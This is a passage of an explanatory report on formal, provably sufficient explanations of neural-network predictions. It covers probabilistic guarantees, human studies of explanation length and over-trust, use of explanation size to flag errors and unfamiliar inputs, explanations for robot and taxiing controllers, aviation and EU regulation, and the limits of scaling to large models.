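The last two rows use the same failure rate for each sensor, but the explanation fails ten times as often when a shared cause, such as a power cut, affects both. An analyst who tested each sensor separately and assumed independence would report 99 per cent.

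Subercaseaux and colleagues' classifier is even more sensitive. Its first feature is almost certain to be enough if each of the other features is on half the time. That probability falls to about 50 per cent if they are on a quarter of the time, and to almost zero if they are on a fifth of the time.

Koriche and colleagues let the user choose how far the random inputs stray from the original. An input's probability is proportional to

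e^(−σ × number of changed features).

At σ = 0, every input is equally likely, as in the first row of the table. At σ = 2.2, each reading changes about one time in ten, as in the second row. The formula can't describe the third row because it always treats the features as independent.

Koriche and colleagues explain a prediction with a weighted sum of at most k features, which also shows the direction of each feature's effect. For a loan at 8 per cent interest, a low debt ratio might contribute −3 points and a short credit history +11. They look for the sum that stays closest to the model's output on random inputs, which is easier than minimising the share of exceptions directly. For a classifier, they prove that among inputs with the same weighted sum as the original, the share with a different label is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the sum's average error, where a larger σ keeps the random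 inputs closer to the original. With five features, this multiplier falls from 32 at σ = 0 to about 1.7 at σ = 2.2, so the guarantee is much stronger for inputs close to the original. However, sampling close to the original makes faults that change many readings at once the least likely to be included.

A single percentage also treats all exceptions as equally bad. In the loan example, an exception is a person with a good income whom the bank turns down but who can appeal. In the braking example, it is an obstacle that only the camera detects and that the vehicle doesn't brake for. Raising the threshold to 99.99 per cent wouldn't help if the remaining 0.01 per cent consisted entirely of obstacles like this.

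An overseer could ask for both kinds of guarantee. Engineers would list the faults that could cause serious harm, and a verifier would prove that the explanation holds for each of them, while a probability would be enough for everything else. If the list for the braking decision were "lidar fails", "radar fails" and "both fail", {camera} would hold for the first two but not the third. The program would have to return {lidar} or {camera, radar}, even if the estimated probability for {camera} were 99 per cent.

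## Do people judge predictions better with short explanations?

No published study seems to have tested whether people judge a neural network's predictions better when given explanations proven sufficient. The evidence on explanation length comes from experiments with rule lists, small statistical models and language models, and most of the explanations were only a few lines long.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists as an open challenge that explanations may be too large for the cognitive limits of human decision makers. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that one item can be a whole group, so "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. By that standard, 300 pixels that form a recognisable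 arrow may count as one item, while 20 scattered pixels count as 20.

The experiments also measure different things: how quickly people answer, which explanation they like, how confident they feel and whether they are right. Oversight depends mainly on the last of these, and in particular on whether people notice wrong predictions. An explanation can be quick to read, popular and reassuring without helping people notice them.

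### Longer explanations take more time

Lage and colleagues tested length directly. Their participants read lists of rules for recommending either meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. Each list had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the recommendation in each line had 2 or 5 terms. Some questions asked participants to work out the system's recommendation, some asked them to check one, and the rest asked whether changing one observation about the alien would change the verdict. The analysis covered 128 people who had passed practice questions. The regressions imply the following effects, with times based on correct answers only.

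| Change | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals | Odds of a right answer, medicines | Odds of a right answer, meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines instead of 2 | 9.4 s | 8.1 s | × 1.26 | × 1.05 |
| 5 terms per line instead of 2 | 7.1 s | 4.7 s | × 0.66 | × 0.70 |
| A "what if" question instead of working out the recommendation | 21.0 s | 13.7 s | × 0.24 | × 0.18 |

People took more time when the lines were longer, but this difference passed the researchers' significance test in only one of the two versions. The researchers write that it was the version about meals, but according to the p-values in their table, it was the one about medicines. Longer lines may also have made people less accurate. The odds of a right answer fell by about a third in both versions, but neither drop passed the test, so they could be due to chance.

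The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they suspect that this made any difficulty with longer explanations show up as slower answers rather than more mistakes. Slower reading is a bigger problem for someone supervising a moving vehicle than for an investigator, who has time to read carefully.

The bottom row probably matters more for oversight, because investigators often ask whether a system would have decided differently if one reading had changed. People got far more of those questions wrong. A contrastive explanation answers them directly, so adding one may help more than shortening the original explanation.

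Rule lists are also an imperfect substitute for formal explanations. Lengthening a list adds cases, only one of which applies, whereas lengthening a sufficient explanation adds conditions to a single case. An experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), which Lage and colleagues cite, may be a closer match. Its participants predicted a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer.

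Grouping features doesn't always help either. In another of Lage and colleagues' experiments, each new concept added about six seconds to people's response time. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition in full instead of giving it a name. Groups of pixels could slow people down in the same way if they don't match anything the viewer already recognises.

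### Removing details or grouping them

Izza and colleagues' inflated explanations keep each feature but replace its exact value with a set of values. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared a similar approach with removing features. They used small programs made of logical rules, so the explanations came directly from the rules that made the decision.

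The 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind of plant, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. A full explanation of why a flower has a scent might mention its spiky leaves, its watery habitat and a head larger than its leaves. One group saw explanations without irrelevant details, such as spiky leaves when every flower in the test had them. A second group saw explanations with grouped values, such as "water or mud". A third group saw explanations with both changes, and a fourth saw the full versions.

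Grouping made people significantly more accurate, both alone and combined with removal, but removal alone didn't. People answered significantly faster only when the explanations combined the two changes, although the paper's summary attributes the time saved to removal. Neither change had a significant effect on confidence.

These results are suggestive at best. The removal group had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and the overall effect on accuracy barely reached significance (p = 0.049). But for data in tables, the results are a reason to spend computing time on widening the ranges of values in an explanation, not only on removing one more feature. This probably doesn't apply to images, because a viewer can't see that a pixel's permitted brightness range has widened.

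The shortened explanation omitted the program's requirement that a flower have spiky leaves to have a scent, so a reader would misclassify a smooth-leaved flower. The test didn't reveal this problem because it contained no such flower. Constraints learned from normal operation carry the same danger, because they can stop holding when equipment fails.

### People often prefer the longer explanation

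Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, cities and films. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and participants chose the more plausible one. Participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they preferred the longer ones.

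Here "plausible" means that a person is likely to accept the explanation. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which participants could not reliably tell whether a rule was valid, so the preference for longer rules is not evidence of better judgment. Overseers should treat it as a warning, because a company could pad a proven explanation with reassuring features without invalidating the proof. Requiring minimal explanations would prevent this, which is a good reason to require them even if short explanations are no easier to use.

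In *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that look much more like formal ones. Their model classifies a car as acceptable or not by adding up a weight for each of six features. The "simple" explanation is the smallest set of favourable features that outweighs all the unfavourable ones.

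One car has a high price, high maintenance costs, four doors, four seats, a big boot and a medium safety rating. The simple explanation of why it is acceptable includes only the seats and the safety rating. The car scores 0.63 using the published weights, which are rounded, and any score above 0 is acceptable. Raising the price from "high" to "very high" would lower the score by 0.66 and make the car unacceptable. Changing any other feature instead could lower it by more than 0.66. So if every feature can take any of its values, the only sufficient explanation includes all six features.

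The researchers compared the simple explanation with two longer ones. One added that the car was acceptable despite its high price and that it would be unacceptable with two seats. The other added that the model accepts 85 out of 100 cars with the same seating and safety rating, an estimate of the explanation's precision. Forty people rated each type from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Simple | With the price and a "what if" | With the share of similar cars |
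|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.71 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| Helps me understand the AI | 4.43 | 5.64 | 5.58 |
| Makes me want to act on the prediction | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| Liked | 3.40 | 5.21 | 5.18 |

Participants rated both longer versions better than the simple one on all four measures. They also wanted explanations to include the features they expected. When an explanation left out the buying price, at least three-quarters of them wanted it. But wanting to act on a prediction is useful only if the prediction is right, and nobody measured whether the longer versions helped people spot a bad one.

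Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found a similar preference among 123 members of the public and five experts, who rated explanations of a reasoning program's conclusions about ships and the weather. People liked the fuller explanations, as long as the low-level logical steps were left out. Similarly, an overseer would probably want to know that the verifier's proof exists and which region it covers, without having to read it.

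None of these studies measured people's preferences between sets of pixels. Someone who wants to see a car's price may mind if a list of six features leaves it out. Nobody would mind an explanation leaving out a particular pixel, though they might well mind if it left out a whole object, such as the arrow on a road sign.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Kulesza and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's soundness ("nothing but the truth") from its completeness ("the whole truth"). Lage and colleagues summarise this qualitative study of a recommendation system as finding that completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. A proof guarantees that an explanation is sound, but choosing the minimum explanation leaves out as much as possible without losing soundness.

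In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four types of explanation of a simple model that estimates the risk of a disease from up to seven measurements. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other.

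When the explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, people answered correctly 85 per cent of the time with a chart of how two measurements affect the prediction, and 68 per cent with a ranking of the measurements by overall importance. They were right 53 per cent of the time with a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the measurements that would alter the prediction, and 50 per cent with the model itself. When the explanation didn't show whether a statement was true or false, the right answer was always "cannot infer". People did best on these statements with counterfactual explanations, scoring 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They did worst with the chart and the ranking, the two explanations they had understood best.

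Among people shown the importance ranking, those who drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support were significantly more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one.

The open statement about the counterfactual explanation concerned how important the listed measurements were, which such an explanation doesn't reveal. An overseer who takes {lidar} to be necessary makes a similar mistake. None of the four types was a sufficient explanation, so the error rate for sufficient explanations could be different. But {lidar} is very easy to understand and leaves a great deal open, and explanations with both properties misled people most in this study.

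Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a complementary one. For the braking decision, it would be enough to add that the vehicle would also have braked if the lidar had read 0. The risk may be greater with an image, because several hundred highlighted pixels look like the heat maps that other methods use to show importance. A viewer could easily assume that the unmarked pixels had no influence, when the proof shows only that changes to them within ε can't change the label.

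### Predicting what the model will do

An auditor needs to know how a model will treat new inputs. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Attribution*, using explanations that resemble sufficient ones. Their program runs Anchors on the objects in a photograph instead of patches of pixels, and uses a generative model to create altered images by adding or removing objects. The resulting rule names objects whose presence is very likely, but not proven, to be enough for the label.

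Eighteen graduate students saw a photograph, the label an image classifier had given it and an explanation of that label. They then saw five altered versions of the photograph and predicted whether the classifier would give each one the same label. Their "yes" answers were right 72.0 per cent of the time when the explanation was a sufficient condition for the label, compared with 63.9 per cent when it was a list of objects weighted by importance.

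The paper's main text gives no significance test for this difference. With 18 students answering ten sets of five questions, chance could just about produce an eight-point gap even if every answer were independent, and answers from the same student aren't independent. The study also had no group without explanations and didn't vary the length of the explanations. The study is weak evidence that the form of a sufficient explanation helps people, and no evidence that a shorter one helps more.

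The students may also have applied the rules too broadly. They answered "yes" for 60 per cent of the images, while in the paper's automated tests such rules for this classifier covered only 22 to 32 per cent. Those tests altered the images in a different way, so the comparison is rough.

In a second task, the students predicted when the label would change. With contrastive explanations, which show what would change the label, 97.0 per cent of their "yes" answers were right, compared with 82.8 per cent with the weighted list. The gap was larger than in the first task, which fits the difficulty Lage and colleagues' participants had with "what if" questions. An auditor with computing time for only one should probably choose a contrastive explanation over a smaller sufficient one.

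These explanations used a few objects that a person can name, and the students could check whether each object was still in the picture. Nobody can check by eye whether several hundred pixels have all kept their exact brightness. A person could use a pixel explanation to predict the label of a new image only with a program that compares the two images.

A larger experiment shows that a bad explanation can make people's predictions worse. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) gathered data from 1,150 people who were learning to predict the decisions of image classifiers. Some of them saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of each image, regardless of what the classifier had used. They predicted less accurately than people who had no explanation. This partly supports the advocates of proof, since a verifier would reject many false explanations. But a proven explanation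 can still be uninformative to the viewer, as the empty set and the whole image both are.

### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well people judge a model's answers, which is the outcome that oversight depends on. They gave high-school graduates a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces before giving its answer.

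| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it compared with giving no explanation, but in their own figures false trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw only the answer. It was lowest, at 40.9 per cent, in the group that saw arguments for and against. The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect.

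The comparison between the full trace and its summary is the closest thing to a test of explanation length. Shortening the explanation made people more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who read the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones, so they made fewer correct judgments overall.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so all of these differences could be due to chance, even the seven-point gap between the first and last rows.

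People were also poor judges of what had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83 per cent of cases, more often than any other explanation. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 66.7 per cent correctly. A regulator who chose explanations by satisfaction survey could therefore pick the most persuasive kind.

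A sufficient explanation resembles the one-sided argument because it supports the model's label whether or not the label is correct. It is true of the model, whereas a language model's argument may not be. But it proves only that the label is stable, and an overseer could mistake this for proof that the label is correct. No experiment has tested how often people make that mistake.

In other tasks the overseer can check the answer by looking at the input. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to classify handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive, with advice from an AI system. Participants relied mainly on the image or the text itself. Explanations in a style the researchers call "inductive" made people follow the advice too readily, even when it was wrong. The researchers also tested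 "abductive" explanations, but they use the word for a way of reasoning, not for a set of features that a verifier has proved sufficient.

Researchers most often test formal explanations on handwritten digits. Someone who can see a clear 3 doesn't need an explanation, whether of 100 pixels or 500, to know that the label "7" is wrong. We would therefore learn little from experiments on digits about how well explanations help with decisions such as loan approvals, where the overseer can't see the right answer.

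A medical study gives some evidence in favour of short explanations. Bussone and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Lage and colleagues, found that very detailed explanations from a clinical decision system increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. Lower trust may be acceptable for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. But if giving no explanation works as well as giving a short one, the benefit comes from leaving out persuasive detail, and a proof does not add to that benefit.

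A direct test of formal explanations would have three groups of people judge both right and wrong predictions, with a minimum explanation, a longer one or none. Each group would need to make nearly 400 judgments of wrong predictions, about four times as many as Palod and colleagues collected, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point improvement in catching errors.

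## Which oversight tasks have formal explanations been tested on?

One research group has tested whether a program can detect a network's errors from the size of the explanations of the network's predictions. This seems to be the only oversight task with a measured success rate. In the other published case studies, researchers computed explanations for an aircraft-taxiing network and two kinds of robot controller and described what they found.

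### Size as a warning sign

A doubtful prediction tends to need a larger explanation. Suppose each of the braking vehicle's sensor readings can fall by at most 0.3. If all three readings are 1, the score is 6 and can't fall below 4.2, so the vehicle brakes in every permitted case and the minimum explanation is the empty set. If all three are 0.5, the score is 3, just above the braking threshold of 2.5. A fall in the radar reading alone wouldn't change the decision, but a 0.3 fall in the camera reading would lower the score to 2.4, below the threshold. The explanation is therefore {lidar, camera}.

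Wu, Li and colleagues found this pattern in networks that read handwritten digits, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), an early paper on VeriX+. For each row of the table below, they compared 300 right predictions with 300 wrong ones. Each free pixel could change by up to 5 per cent. The "attacked" images are digits that the researchers had altered to fool a different network.

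| Training and images | Accuracy | Pixels, right predictions | Pixels, wrong predictions | No pixel needed, right | No pixel needed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 93.76% | 177 | 399 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 23.66% | 466 | 562 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 92.85% | 128 | 311 | 52.3% | 2% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.66% | 299 | 536 | 6.7% | 0.3% |

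The average sizes leave out images where no permitted change could alter the label, so no pixel had to be fixed. Counting those explanations as size zero hardly changes the first row, which becomes 170 pixels against 398, but it changes the third row a lot, to 61 against 305.

Correct predictions can also have large explanations. With ordinary training, explanations of correct predictions on attacked images averaged 466 pixels, more than those of wrong predictions on ordinary images. Explanation size seems to measure how easily small changes could flip the predicted label, which can be easy even when the label is correct.

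To test whether the size of an explanation helps detect errors, Wu and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong predictions on digits, and the same numbers on traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on 700 predictions to distinguish right from wrong, and tested it on the other 300. It classified each test prediction by finding the training predictions most similar in explanation size and in the network's confidence, which is the probability the network assigned to its chosen label. Its accuracy was 82 per cent on digits and 73 per cent on traffic signs. Another type of classifier reached 83 and 75 per cent, but with 300 test cases the differences between the two classifiers could easily be due to chance.

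Half of the predictions in this test were wrong, a much higher share than an overseer would normally see. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 82 per cent of wrong predictions and 82 per cent of correct ones, and the digit network has its usual accuracy of 93.76 per cent. Out of 1,000 images, about 62 predictions are wrong, and the detector flags 51 of them. It also flags 169 correct predictions, so more than three-quarters of its alarms are false. An overseer with time to review 220 images might accept that if they would otherwise miss all 62 errors. A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

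### Does size add anything to cheaper signals?

The network produces its confidence along with the label, without extra computation. VeriX+ took an average of 28 seconds to produce an explanation for the simpler digit network and 150 to 251 seconds for the two traffic-sign networks. Explaining 1,000 digits would therefore take about eight hours on the researchers' workstation. Suspicious images probably take longer than average because their explanations are larger.

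Wu and colleagues describe explanation size alone as "competitive" with confidence at detecting errors. The 82 per cent comes from using both together, so it doesn't show how much size contributed. Size could in principle add information, because two predictions can have the same confidence even if the network's scores change much faster around one input than around the other, and only explanation size would reflect that difference.

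A single verifier query may provide much of the same information. It checks whether any permitted change to the whole image can alter the label. If none can, the image passes and the empty set is sufficient. On the adversarially trained network, 52.3 per cent of correctly classified images passed, as did 2 per cent of misclassified ones. If those samples are typical, about 4,870 of every 10,000 ordinary images would pass, and about 14 of those would be misclassified. The error rate would be 0.3 per cent among images that passed and nearly 14 per cent among the rest. An overseer could send only the second group for review, without computing any explanations. These rates are rough because the 2 per cent is only six images.

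Explanation size can also detect errors without a verifier confirming each explanation, as long as larger explanations go with more errors. FAME's first stage takes about half a second per digit to estimate which pixels can vary, although its explanations are often larger than necessary. Nobody seems to have tested whether the sizes of these rough explanations detect errors as well as the sizes of verified ones. That experiment would take little compute and is probably the first one to try.

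### Could training for short explanations spoil the signal?

Adversarial training made explanations smaller, and their size still helped to distinguish wrong predictions from right ones. On attacked images, wrong predictions had explanations 1.2 times as large as right ones before this training and 1.8 times as large after it. On ordinary images, the ratio rose slightly, even excluding images that needed no fixed pixels. However, the share of wrong predictions that needed no fixed pixels rose from 0.3 to 2 per cent, and an overseer relying on size would have trusted all of these.

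But adversarial training shortens explanations only indirectly, by rewarding the network for keeping the correct label when an image changes slightly. Rewarding short explanations directly could give a different result. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same label has an empty explanation for every prediction, including the wrong ones. Training also rewards accuracy, which should rule this out, but a network could still become equally stable around its right and wrong answers. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained their self-explaining networks with a direct penalty on explanation size, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a short explanation from one of them means the prediction is right. A developer who wants to use size as a warning should test it again after every change in training.

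### Images from somewhere else

A network trained on digits labels every image as a digit, even a photograph of a frog. An overseer would want to know when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested whether the size of an explanation could reveal this, using 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs. They converted the photographs and signs to greyscale and cropped them to the size of a digit image.

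They measured the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50 per cent and perfect separation 100 per cent. Explanation size scored 93 per cent for photographs and 98 per cent for traffic signs, better than confidence in both cases.

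This is stronger evidence that explanation size is useful than the error-detection test, because size alone beat the free signal. But the task was easy. Digit images are mostly black background, unlike most photographs and traffic signs, so counting black pixels would probably separate them almost as well in a fraction of a second. A harder and more realistic test would use handwritten letters, or digits from a scanner with a dirty lens. In a clinic, a foreign image is more likely to be a scan from an unfamiliar machine than an everyday photograph.

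### Taxiing an aircraft

The explanations of the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance to the centreline included the painted lines and a patch of empty ground. Wu and colleagues reported this test under the heading "Deployment", but they ran it on sampled camera views, not on an aircraft in service.

These explanations could reassure an engineer that the network responds to the lines a pilot would also use. They could also help the engineer choose new test pictures. If the network relies on a patch of ground being empty, tyre marks, snow or a stray painted arrow there might shift its estimate, so the engineer could add pictures with these features to the test set. The researchers in the case study did not do this, and they neither found a fault nor changed the network.

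The examples may also make the network look better than it is. The study shows six pictures with the true distance and the network's estimate. Their average error is about 0.10 metres, compared with 0.82 metres over the whole test set. An auditor would learn more from the pictures with the largest errors, because their explanations might show which irrelevant parts of the image affected the estimates.

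The researchers suggest that changes in brightness due to the weather would not compromise taxiing, because they allowed shifts of up to 5 per cent. The proof doesn't establish this, because it holds the pixels in the explanation at their exact values, and a passing cloud would darken those pixels too. If a minimal explanation contains any pixels at all, some combination of shifts of up to 5 per cent across the whole picture pushes the estimate outside the tolerance. A cloud may not produce that combination, since it darkens the whole picture fairly evenly. An engineer could check this by running the verifier on shifts that make all the pixels darker or lighter together.

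The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the tolerance, δ. A tolerance of ten centimetres would be useful on a taxiway, but one of several metres might allow the aircraft to leave the taxiway. The guarantee is also relative to the original estimate, not the aircraft's true position, so any error in the original remains.

These explanations are too slow to help during taxiing. With shifts of up to 3 per cent, VeriX took an average of 115 seconds per picture on a network with 20 hidden units, during which an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second would travel more than a kilometre. On a convolutional network, the average was nearly two and a half hours.

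### Controllers that act over many steps

A taxiing aircraft or a delivery robot makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what its sensors read next. An investigator may need to explain the whole sequence of decisions that led to a collision. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) extended sufficient explanations to such sequences in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*.

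Suppose a controller passed through states s₁ to sₖ and took actions a₁ to aₖ. A transition rule specifies which states can follow which. An explanation is a list of feature sets E₁ to Eₖ, one for each step, such that

every sequence of states that obeys the transition rule and agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ at each step i produces the same actions a₁ to aₖ.

The transition rule can make explanations much shorter. In one of the paper's examples, a network has three on-off inputs, and fixing the third is enough to guarantee the network's action. That input also keeps its value from one step to the next. Separate explanations of two steps would each fix it, but a joint explanation fixes it only at the first step, because the rule then determines its value at the second.

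To find a minimal explanation, the program runs the deletion algorithm on each step in order. While it works on one step, all later states stay fixed, so it only has to check whether that step's action can change. Each check therefore needs only one copy of the network. The alternative is to join a copy for every step into one large network, which can make the verifier's work grow exponentially.

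To find a minimum explanation, the program works backwards from contrastive sets. It looks for features that could change the action at some step, then checks whether the earlier steps allow those features to take the necessary values. The earlier steps may allow this without further changes, allow it only if some earlier features change too, or rule it out. Once the program has all the possible contrastive sets, it picks the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each.

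The researchers tested two kinds of controller. The GridWorld controller moves an agent across a 10-by-10 grid to a target, using eight inputs for the agent's position, the target's position and nearby obstacles. The TurtleBot controller steers a wheeled robot, using seven lidar readings and two inputs for the direction and distance of the robot's target. The networks had only 16 and 64 hidden units. The table gives the average number of values fixed over the whole sequence, the average time and the share of runs that finished within three hours per step.

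| Method | GridWorld | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum explanation of each step separately | 35, 4 s, 98.3% | 17, 77 s, 100% |
| Minimal explanation of the whole sequence | 18, 1 s, 99.7% | 6, 764 s, 97.1% |
| Minimum explanation of the whole sequence | 7, 39 s, 99.7% | 5, 267 s, 96.8% |

For TurtleBot, finding a minimum explanation was faster than finding a minimal one. This is unusual and probably depends on each step having only nine features.

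In one eight-step GridWorld run, the agent's sensors produced 64 values, and fixing five of them was enough to guarantee the whole path. One of the five was a sensor reading at the sixth step, and the other four described positions at the start. An investigator could conclude that, with those five fixed, no change to the other 59 values allowed by the transition rule would have altered the agent's path.

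That conclusion is alarming if the transition rule allows one of the free readings to show an obstacle directly ahead, because the proof then shows that the agent would have driven into it. If the rule excludes that reading, the proof doesn't cover an obstacle that suddenly appears. An engineer has to read the rule to know which case applies, and the paper's example doesn't discuss this.

The rule for TurtleBot assumes that only the robot moves. Apart from the last step, the tested sequences consisted only of left or right turns on the spot. After each 30-degree turn, six of the seven lidar readings must reappear exactly, shifted by one position, which is one reason five values can explain a whole sequence. A person walking past the robot would break the rule and the proof would no longer apply, so the explanations might help after a collision with a wall but not with a pedestrian.

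Bassan and colleagues also tested explanations from LIME and SHAP with the same number of features as their own minimum explanations. For single steps, between 2 and 23 per cent were sufficient, depending on the method and the controller. For sequences of six or more steps, none were. This is a hard test, because there are more than seven million ways to choose five values from 64 and perhaps only a few are sufficient. It shows that LIME and SHAP rarely find a minimum explanation, but not how many more features they would need for a sufficient one.

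While a robot is moving, its overseer may care more about preventing a bad action than about explaining it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee about the controller's behaviour through a program called a shield, which calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit the user sets. A decision tree classifies the current state for the user as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. In a critical state, a second tree shows which actions the shield still allows. In a dangerous state, every action is too risky, so the system falls back on a chosen action such as braking or landing. A sufficient explanation can be valid even when the controller is about to crash, so it does not guarantee safe behaviour.

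### Use outside research

*FAME* tested formal explanations on handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. None of the networks came from an aircraft, although the aircraft manufacturer Airbus helped to develop the method. Two of the paper's five researchers work for Airbus and for IRT Saint-Exupéry, a French research institute, and their program uses DECOMON, a verification library that Airbus publishes. The work also belongs to DEEL, a research programme funded by industrial partners and the French state. This involvement suggests that Airbus considers the method worth investigating.

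Elsewhere in aviation, researchers still use heuristic methods. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) discusses SHAP, LIME and decision trees as ways to show controllers why a system recommends an action. It also says that air traffic control needs accurate and fast explanations. A method that takes minutes per prediction is too slow for this.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has treated explainability as a basic part of trustworthy AI since its early guidance, where it defined explainability as giving people understandable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results. In the same guidance, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough and may have to manage the remaining risk in other ways. EASA presented its first paper as early notice of its "possible expectations" and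 explored explainability further in a second version, but neither paper is binding law.

EASA is preparing binding rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), which it wrote in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications cover explainability and human oversight, and the requirements for a system depend on its authority and its effect on safety. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

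In addition to the rule on human oversight in Article 14, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). It also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).

None of these provisions requires a proof that an explanation is sufficient, and EASA's public summaries of its proposal show no sign of such a requirement. There also seems to be no public record of a deployed neural network whose overseers rely on formal explanations. The EU is also simplifying its AI rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI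 Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) describes new rules that apply from 2 December.

A company could still voluntarily offer a formal explanation as evidence that it complies. A refused loan applicant might learn that their income and debts were enough for the refusal, whatever their other answers on the form. This explanation would be clear, and the proof would make it reliable. A list of 356 pixels explaining how a traffic sign was classified would be equally reliable, but probably not meaningful to anyone.

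## Could formal explanations be computed for today's largest models?

Formal explanations cannot currently be computed for today's largest models. The largest network with published formal explanations seems to have about 17 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 10,000 times as many, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because language models read and write text, and the definition of a sufficient explanation fits text poorly.

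### The largest networks explained so far

*FAME* presents the first formal explanations of ResNet-2B, a network with seven main layers and just over 100,000 parameters that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. De Palma and colleagues explained predictions of a much larger network, CNN-7, which has 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 hidden units, and a smaller one, CNN-3. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 1,024 pixels each.

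| Network | Parameters | ε | Photographs | Pixels in explanation | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | over 100,000 | 2/255 | 100 | 783 | about 32 min |
| CNN-3 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 10 | 462 | 19 min |
| CNN-7 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 3 | 733 | 109 min |

The figure of 783 pixels comes from FAME's full procedure, which freed 241 pixels on average. Oddly, the repeated rounds without the final tests freed more pixels, 476. FAME's traffic-sign results show a similar oddity.

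None of these explanations has been proven minimal. On ResNet-2B, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. On CNN-7, the verifier found counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels and was inconclusive on the rest. Under the standard definition, it ran for seven hours per photograph and found no counterexamples.

CNN-7 is also easier to verify than most networks of its size, because its developers trained it to resist small changes to the input. An ordinary network with 17 million parameters would probably be much harder to verify.

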